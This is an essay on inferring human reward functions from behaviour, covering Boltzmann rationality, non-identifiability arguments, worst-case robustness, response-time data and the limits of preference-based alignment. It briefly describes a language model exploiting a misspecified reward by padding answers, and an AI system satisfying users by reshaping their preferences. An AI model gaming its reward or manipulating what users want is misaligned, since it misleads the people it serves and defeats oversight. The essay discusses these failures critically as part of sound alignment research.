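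These tests favoured the method. The unknown was a single number, such as the landing pad's position, which left little room for ambiguity. In the test with human data, the researchers also improved their models by mixing a policy that imitated the players into a near-optimal one, so each improvement moved straight towards the truth. A psychologist who corrects one bias in a model but leaves another can't be sure that the correction will do the same.

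### Experiments with wrong models

Earlier simulations had shown that a wrong model can do more harm than irrational behaviour. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with various biases and compared two analysts, one who knew the bias and one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The loss from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between biases. When the analyst knew the bias, some irrational people revealed more about their rewards than an optimal person would.

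One simulated person could look only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward because a better one was beyond that range. An analyst using the Boltzmann model could explain this choice only by inferring that the nearby reward was not much smaller than the distant one, and so mistook the person's limited foresight for a preference.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied what happens when an analyst is wrong about a person's options. A gardener who has no land will always sell her seedlings, and an analyst who thinks she could have planted them will infer that she doesn't care for gardening. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

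Both papers predate the distance-based theorems, and their simulations can't show how often real analysts make such mistakes. They do show that mistakes about short sight and missing options, which are common in human life, can cause large errors without the extreme rewards in Skalse and Abate's worst cases.

### When nobody knows the model

An analyst who doesn't trust any behavioural model might try to learn it from the same data as the reward function. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this can't work without further assumptions. Their argument has four premises:

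1. The observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and nothing else about her.
2. Her behaviour comes from a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner includes all her biases and errors, and her policy is p(R).
3. Any function from reward functions to policies could be her planner.
4. If several pairs of planner and reward function reproduce her policy, the observer prefers the simplest pair, meaning the one with the shortest computer program.

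The first three premises imply that no amount of behaviour can rule out any reward function, because some planner produces her policy from it. The gardener who plants 85 percent of the time could be any of these people:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Usually picks the action with the higher value | Her true rewards |
| Usually picks the action with the lower value | Her true rewards with the signs reversed |
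| Plants 85 percent of the time, whatever the rewards | Zero everywhere |

The first person is roughly rational, the second is anti-rational and the third is indifferent. A helper who believed the first account would water the crop, and one who believed the second would dig it up. Unlike in the standard models, behaviour here doesn't even reveal which of two actions is better.

The core of the argument is that the fourth premise fails to break the tie. The shortest program for the true pair can be turned into a program for the anti-rational pair by adding two instructions, one that reverses the signs of the rewards and another that reverses them back before the planner uses them. A program for the indifferent pair can run the original program to compute what the person does, then have the new planner do that regardless of the rewards. These additions have a fixed length however complicated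 the person is, so the false pairs are at most slightly more complex than the true one.

The false pairs may also be simpler than the true one. The true pair contains information about which of her actions are mistakes, and the indifferent pair can omit this because her policy can be described without it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect a preference for simplicity to favour the false pairs. This last step is less secure than the others because comparisons of program length depend on the programming language, but the argument still removes the observer's reason to trust simplicity as a guide to the true pair.

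### Assumptions that break the tie

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to infer rewards must reject one of them. One option is to add data from tasks where the reward is known. If an experimenter pays the gardener a fixed sum for each crop, the analyst can learn from her choices how she plans, including how she discounts the future, and then use that to infer her rewards elsewhere.

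In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues explored this approach with a method that learned a shared bias from behaviour on many similar tasks, instead of assuming one. Assuming that the bias is shared isn't enough to identify the rewards, because an anti-rational planner with reversed rewards on every task fits the behaviour equally well. The analyst also needs some known rewards, or a starting assumption that the person is close to optimal. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team found it difficult to learn biases without such prior knowledge.

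An analyst who uses known rewards must assume that the gardener wants the money, which her behaviour can't prove, and that she plans the same way when nobody pays her. The second assumption is doubtful because people's consistency in Chen and colleagues' experiment was unrelated to their consistency in the supermarket.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which specify what counts as a mistake or a preference and can't be derived from observation alone. An analyst might assume that people mean it when they say they regret a choice, or that a revised choice, like those in the experiments on axioms, is closer to what they want. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. A standard behavioural model builds them into a formula, whereas stating them openly lets others dispute them.

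If a person's most likely action in every state is the best one, Skalse and Abate's theorem on the Boltzmann model implies that her behaviour identifies her best policies, whatever else is true of the noise in her choices. This fairly weak assumption rules out the anti-rational and indifferent planners. But the result still requires the right discount factor and dynamics, and the assumption fails for the hyperbolic gardener if her patient choices are the ones that count as best.

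### Choosing for the worst case

If several reward functions remain possible, an analyst can look for a decision that is acceptable under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the remaining candidates the feasible set. They observe that most algorithms pick an arbitrary member and treat it as the truth. They propose instead to choose the decision x that minimises the largest possible loss,

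max L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set,

where L(r, x) is the loss from x if r is the true reward function. The size of this worst-case loss also tells the analyst whether the data are good enough for the intended use.

Suppose the gardener planted 85 percent of the time when there was no frost, and frost now kills 70 percent of plantings. If her rewards for planting, selling and harvesting all lie between 0 and 3, the reward functions that fit her earlier behaviour put the value of planting anywhere from 0.19 below that of selling to 1.7 above it. An analyst who must recommend one action should recommend planting, because she would lose at most 0.19 by planting but could lose 1.7 by selling. Under her true rewards, selling is in fact slightly better, so the recommendation is wrong, but she loses little by following it. The range depends heavily on the assumed limits on her rewards, and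 her behaviour provides no evidence for those limits.

Lazzati and Metelli developed an algorithm for estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. In their example, a simulated person called Alice values three objects differently and prefers one route past them to another by 0.39. Six pieces of feedback about her preferences left every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82, whereas a value chosen arbitrarily from the range could be off by up to 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the feedback didn't establish which route Alice prefers.

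When the goal is to report a reward function rather than a decision, the safest answer may lie outside the feasible set. Such an answer is a compromise between the candidate reward functions, and its predictions can contradict the data.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward function is in the feasible set, so a wrong behavioural model can still invalidate the guarantee. An analyst can allow for this by assuming less, for example only that the person's policy earns a total reward within some margin of the optimum. This makes the set larger and the worst case worse. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's premises, the set contains every reward function, and the method can't do better than a decision without any data.

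### People who are still learning

Most behavioural models also assume that a person's policy stays the same while the analyst watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) drops this assumption. One of its examples is a film recommendation system whose user is still finding out which genres she likes.

The first case is a learner whose average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. An observer can predict her best action by assuming it is whatever she did last, and the observer's total loss is then at most slightly higher than hers. But in general the observer can recover nothing more, just as with someone who acts optimally from the start.

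The other kind of learner makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true rewards over time. An observer can infer the rewards from the overall frequency of each action, as if the learner had known them all along. For example, suppose the learner plants half the time for 20 seasons, then learns what a harvest is worth and plants 85 percent of the time. The true gap in value between planting and selling is 1.7, and the observer would infer a gap of 1.27 after 100 seasons and 1.68 after 1,000.

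Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way, though the bound is weak if the learner rarely takes some actions. When actions affect later states, the method recovers Q-values, so the ambiguity from shaping remains. It is still a conjecture that some algorithm can also match the learner's eventual policy at a similar rate.

The proof assumes that the observer knows the temperature and that the learner's estimates eventually become correct. A real gardener has far fewer than 1,000 seasons. If she discounts hyperbolically, more experience may teach her exactly how good a ripe crop is without making her more willing to wait for it.

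## Whether an identification theorem gives assurance

A developer who fits a reward function to people's choices may want to know whether an AI system can safely act on it. An identification theorem offers some reassurance, but its guarantee is conditional. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) summarises the logic of empirical research as "assumptions + data → conclusions", and a theorem establishes only the step from the assumptions and data to the conclusions.

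### The argument for assurance

The argument needs five premises:

1. The theorem is valid.
2. Its axioms hold closely enough for these people and this task.
3. Small violations of the axioms cause only small errors in the inferred reward function.
4. The differences between the reward functions that the theorem leaves open don't matter for the intended use.
5. The system operates only under conditions like those in which people made their choices.

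With enough data and a sound method of estimation, it follows that the fitted reward function is a safe guide for that use.

A computer-checked proof establishes that a theorem is valid. The greater risk is that people draw conclusions that don't follow from the theorem. In a 2010 paper, Manski distinguishes deductive errors from assumptions that are too strong to be credible. Citing a valid representation theorem to show that a small dataset determines a person's utility function is a deductive error.

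To show that the axioms hold closely enough, researchers would have to ask the same kinds of people the same kinds of questions repeatedly, and include questions that could expose violations. Even then, the result may depend on what they assume about noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a case in which Buschena and Zilberman analysed the same choices in two ways. When they assumed that errors were equally variable across questions, the results favoured rivals to expected utility. When they let the variability differ, no rival improved on expected utility. Researchers cannot check such assumptions directly, because they cannot observe utility. The Boltzmann model allows for noisy choices, but it also assumes a lot about what people know. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person must know the exact value of every action, which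 makes the model an odd description of someone with limited knowledge.

Whether small violations of a theorem's assumptions cause small errors depends on the model. In a Bradley-Terry model, a slight change in choice probabilities changes the best-fitting scores only slightly, so only close rankings can flip, as long as no choice is nearly unanimous and the mix of comparisons stays the same. Inverse reinforcement learning is more sensitive. Skalse and Abate proved that a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a badly wrong reward function. A developer can reply that this happens only when the inferred rewards are extreme, but ruling out extreme rewards requires a further assumption about what people value.

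A developer can check whether the remaining ambiguity matters by testing whether every reward function in the class leads to the same decision. This check can miss a serious error, because the class contains only functions that fit the data under the assumed model. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the short-sighted walker from the earlier simulations sees the whole map and chooses optimally, every reward function that fits makes the nearby reward the better one to walk to, even though it isn't.

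Keeping the system within the conditions of the data is difficult because training changes those conditions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable a response really is, s is an irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose s measures length and α is 0.8. A concise answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.74, and a padded answer with q = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.76. If annotators seldom saw padded answers, this mistake hardly affected the fit. But a language model trained to maximise the reward will produce many of them.

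### The argument that theorems give false comfort

A critic can accept every proof and still object that people trust the unproved premises because the theorem is proved, and that when those premises are false, a good fit to the data hides it.

*What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) defends axioms, but it also shows how a proof can make a theory more persuasive without improving its fit to data. If 78 percent of people make choices that fit utility maximisation, then 78 percent satisfy the equivalent axioms. In an imaginary debate, a sceptic doubts that people maximise utility functions, and an economist replies that the theory requires little more than transitive choices. The two descriptions are equivalent, but the second sounds much more modest. Gilboa and colleagues consider this a legitimate use of logic, and suggest that axioms can act as a "rhetorical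 substitute for data" when a theory is hard to test. A critic would object to using rhetoric in place of data.

Manski calls a related temptation "the lure of incredible certitude". Scientists and the public reward strong conclusions, so researchers make assumptions stronger than they can defend. According to his "law of decreasing credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Identifying a single reward function usually takes stronger assumptions than identifying a range of possible ones, so the more precise result may deserve less trust.

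A model can fit a person's choices well and still be wrong about her preferences. Steinhardt and Evans gave an example in 2017. A woman spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her goal but gets a few details wrong might be right on only 98. An algorithm that selects for accuracy would choose the first model, and would then predict that she'd carry on with the task even if someone offered her a shortcut to the goal.

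Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal for a person would predict finer details of how she works, and so would eventually predict her behavior better than a model with the wrong goal. They reply that this isn't guaranteed. For example, linguistic theory implies that sentences have a tree structure, but the language models that predicted text best had treated it essentially as a sequence of words.

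Offering the woman a shortcut would expose the mistake. No such test would work for their other example, Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behavior across a wide range of circumstances, but he may smoke only because he is addicted.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the general point in 2015 by considering an analyst with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He called inferring the person's goals from this table the "easy goal inference problem", and argued that even this problem was far from solved. A perfect model of her behaviour would let a machine imitate her, but to do better the machine must know which of her actions are mistakes, and accurate prediction does not reveal that. He therefore considered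 the model of her errors the central part of the problem.

### What defenders can reply

One reply is that every measurement involves idealisation. Gilboa and colleagues point out that consumer theory treats purchases as observable at all prices, although nobody will ever see what people buy when a car costs $10 and petrol costs $5,000 a gallon. That is true, but unlike an engineer who ignores friction, someone who fits a reward function usually doesn't know even roughly how large the resulting error is. The reply is therefore adequate only with evidence that the errors are small.

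A better reply is that people can test an axiom once it has been stated. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Tversky liked to boast that he could devise an experiment to refute any axiom. Axioms can also reveal a flaw in a theory without any experiment. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, originally covered only lotteries with very few prizes. An obvious way to extend it was to replace each probability p with a decision weight f(p). But suppose f(0.05) is 0.10 and f(0.10) is 0.15. Replacing a 10 percent chance of $100 with a 5 percent chance of $100 and a 5 percent chance of $99 then raises the total weight from 0.15 to 0.20, so the formula can favour a lottery that is plainly worse. Fishburn showed in 1978 that the formula avoids such results only if f is linear, which reduces it to expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman later adopted a different formula.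 Such scrutiny works well for transitivity or stochastic dominance, but it can't establish whether Bob values smoking.

Defenders also argue that informal methods make the same assumptions without stating them. Skalse writes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025) that any method of learning rewards relies on assumptions about ethics and psychology, explicit or implicit. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of an airline pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. An analyst who learns values from video must decide whether the blow is evidence of what the pilot values. If the analyst uses ready-made software to label actions, its labels settle this contentious question unnoticed. This is a strong argument for stating assumptions, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

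A developer who finds an assumption too strong can drop it and accept a less exact answer, as Manski recommends. Suppose 20 percent of annotators skip a comparison, and 70 percent of the others pick A. If the people who skipped it have the same preferences as those who answered, 70 percent of all annotators prefer A. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 56 to 76 percent. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range, but all of it is above 50 percent, so a majority prefers A.

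### Why negative results hold more widely

A theorem that rules out identification still holds under weaker assumptions, but a theorem that establishes it may not. A model can be treated as a list of possible people, each with a reward function and a way of acting on it. If two people on the list have different reward functions but would produce the same data, that data can't distinguish their reward functions. Weakening the model's assumptions only adds people to the list, so the same data still can't distinguish the two reward functions.

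Identification requires that no two people with materially different reward functions would produce the same data. It can therefore fail when the list of possible people grows, because each person added might produce the same data as someone already on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A natural explanation is that she gets more utility from an apple than from an orange. But if her utility can depend in any way on the whole sequence of purchases, it might be 1 for this sequence and 0 for every other. Her purchases fit both explanations, and the second gives no idea of what she would choose in any other situation.

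One case from inverse reinforcement learning looks like an exception but isn't. A gardener who plants 85 percent of the time may have no preferences if the analyst assumes optimal choice, but must prefer planting if the analyst assumes Boltzmann noise. Switching assumptions replaces one list of candidates with another rather than adding candidates to the first. If the model allows both optimal and Boltzmann-noisy gardeners, an indifferent gardener is a candidate again.

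Negative theorems are therefore more dependable, but they aren't always more important. Some require only a single pair of reward functions that the data can't separate, and one of the two may be as strange as that of the gardener who values planting at −180 and harvesting at 203. A developer may reasonably exclude such a reward function, but then has another assumption to defend.

When a theorem shows that a learning method fails, a better method may still succeed with the same data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can fail to learn a new person's preferences however many of her pairwise choices it is given. Their proof covers only a simplified one-layer network, although they present the result as a fundamental limit of pairwise choices.

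Suppose there is a single feature, and one person has a score gap of 1 between two responses and picks the better one 73 percent of the time, while another has a gap of 3 and picks it 95 percent of the time. The simplified network in effect subtracts the share of worse picks from the share of better ones, which gives about 0.46 and 0.90, and multiplies the result by a fixed number. If that number gives the right gap for the first person, it gives about 2 instead of 3 for the second. Calculating the log-odds would give both gaps correctly, so the choices identify these people's preferences even though the network fails to recover them.

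### What richer data cost

The argument about wider models applies only when the data stay the same. New kinds of data can distinguish between people whose choices look alike, and response times are the best-studied example. If stronger preferences lead to faster choices, response times can reveal a preference without any assumption about the noise.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the noise is also symmetric, an analyst can use response times to infer preferences between options that a person never compared. Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee 80 percent of the time and tea over water 90 percent of the time. For each pair, the analyst takes her response times when she picked tea and finds the time at percentile (1 − p)/p, where p is how often she picked tea. This is the 25th percentile for coffee and the 11th for water. If the time is longer for coffee, then coffee is closer to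 tea in value than water is, so she prefers coffee to water.

Here the theorem replaces an assumption about noise with one about speed. If the model also includes people whose speed is unrelated to the strength of their preferences, and again allows any noise, the original ambiguity returns.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to recover the average strength of preference in a group, which also can't be recovered from anonymous choices alone. They assume that each person follows the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at an average rate equal to the difference in utility between two responses until it reaches a boundary at b or −b. In the earlier example where 60 percent of people pick A, the 20 percent who strongly prefer B would decide more than four times as fast, on average, as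 those who mildly prefer A.

Their estimate counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results. If b is 1, the weight is 9 for a choice made after 0.1 units of time, about 1 after 0.5 units and less than 0.2 after 1 unit. The average converges to the true average preference even if each person answers only one question. They also show how to estimate b from the response times. In tests on simulated data and on people's choices between payments at different times, this method matched one that was given the correct b. An estimate based on choices alone stopped improving before it reached the right answer.

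The proof assumes that everyone shares the same b. If some annotators are simply hastier than others, the method may overestimate the strength of their preferences. Since fast choices get the largest weights, a habit of quickly picking the longer response could also distort the average. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, so nobody knows how serious these problems would be in practice.

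*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) relies on judgments of single responses. It assumes that the reward for each response is normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation that can differ between responses. Comparisons alone can't determine the means and standard deviations, because the predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every mean or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

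The remedy is to learn how often each response exceeds two fixed thresholds. Suppose "acceptable" corresponds to a reward of 0 and "excellent" to 1. If 84 percent of judgments rate an answer at least acceptable and 50 percent rate it excellent, its reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. This works only if the thresholds mean the same thing for every kind of response. If people demand more of medical advice than of a poem before they call it acceptable, the rewards for the two aren't on a common scale.

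In all these cases the negative result still holds for the original data, and the positive result depends on a new assumption. Adding the assumption can be worthwhile, since researchers may be able to test it separately. For instance, they could measure how long people take to answer questions where the strength of their preference is known from other evidence.

### Whether preferences are the right target

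Skalse is the most optimistic about what such theory can achieve. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* calls for quantitative safety guarantees based on explicit, auditable assumptions, and argues that purely empirical methods can't provide enough assurance for very powerful AI systems. It focuses on rewards because a chess program that only imitates people can't far surpass them, whereas one that maximises a reward can.

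Skalse doesn't expect any behavioural model to be exactly right, and concludes that researchers should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning if slight errors in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. On this view, negative theorems are valuable because they show which methods not to trust. In a comment below the article, Skalse adds that the research could come close to solving the problem of specifying goals for AI systems, or else show precisely why reward learning can't solve it. That seems too hopeful, because mathematics can establish which assumptions a method needs but not whether people satisfy them.

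Christiano thinks inferring goals already works in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. It may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also limit reward learning to narrow uses, but for a different reason. When people buy groceries, they readily trade quality against cost, so a reward function can represent what they want. But people may be unable to weigh some values against each other, such as political freedom in one country and material security in another. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect or adapt to their circumstances. There may therefore be no single reward function for a theorem to identify over a whole life.

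They do suggest a way to improve behavioural models. Many apparent errors may be sensible uses of limited time and attention, and a model that assumes this might rule out the absurd possibility that people are trying to get what they least want. They present this direction as promising but do not prove that it would make preferences identifiable.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a problem that would remain even if people's choices perfectly satisfied a theorem's axioms. People form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a system can satisfy its users by changing what they want. If we test only whether users get what they say they prefer, we can't distinguish such a system from one that respects their wishes.

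Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as the standards for a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. This would avoid treating a person's current preferences as the final authority. But if developers learn the standards from human judgments, they still need to know how those judgments vary with wording, error and disagreement, and what they could learn from an unlimited number of such judgments.
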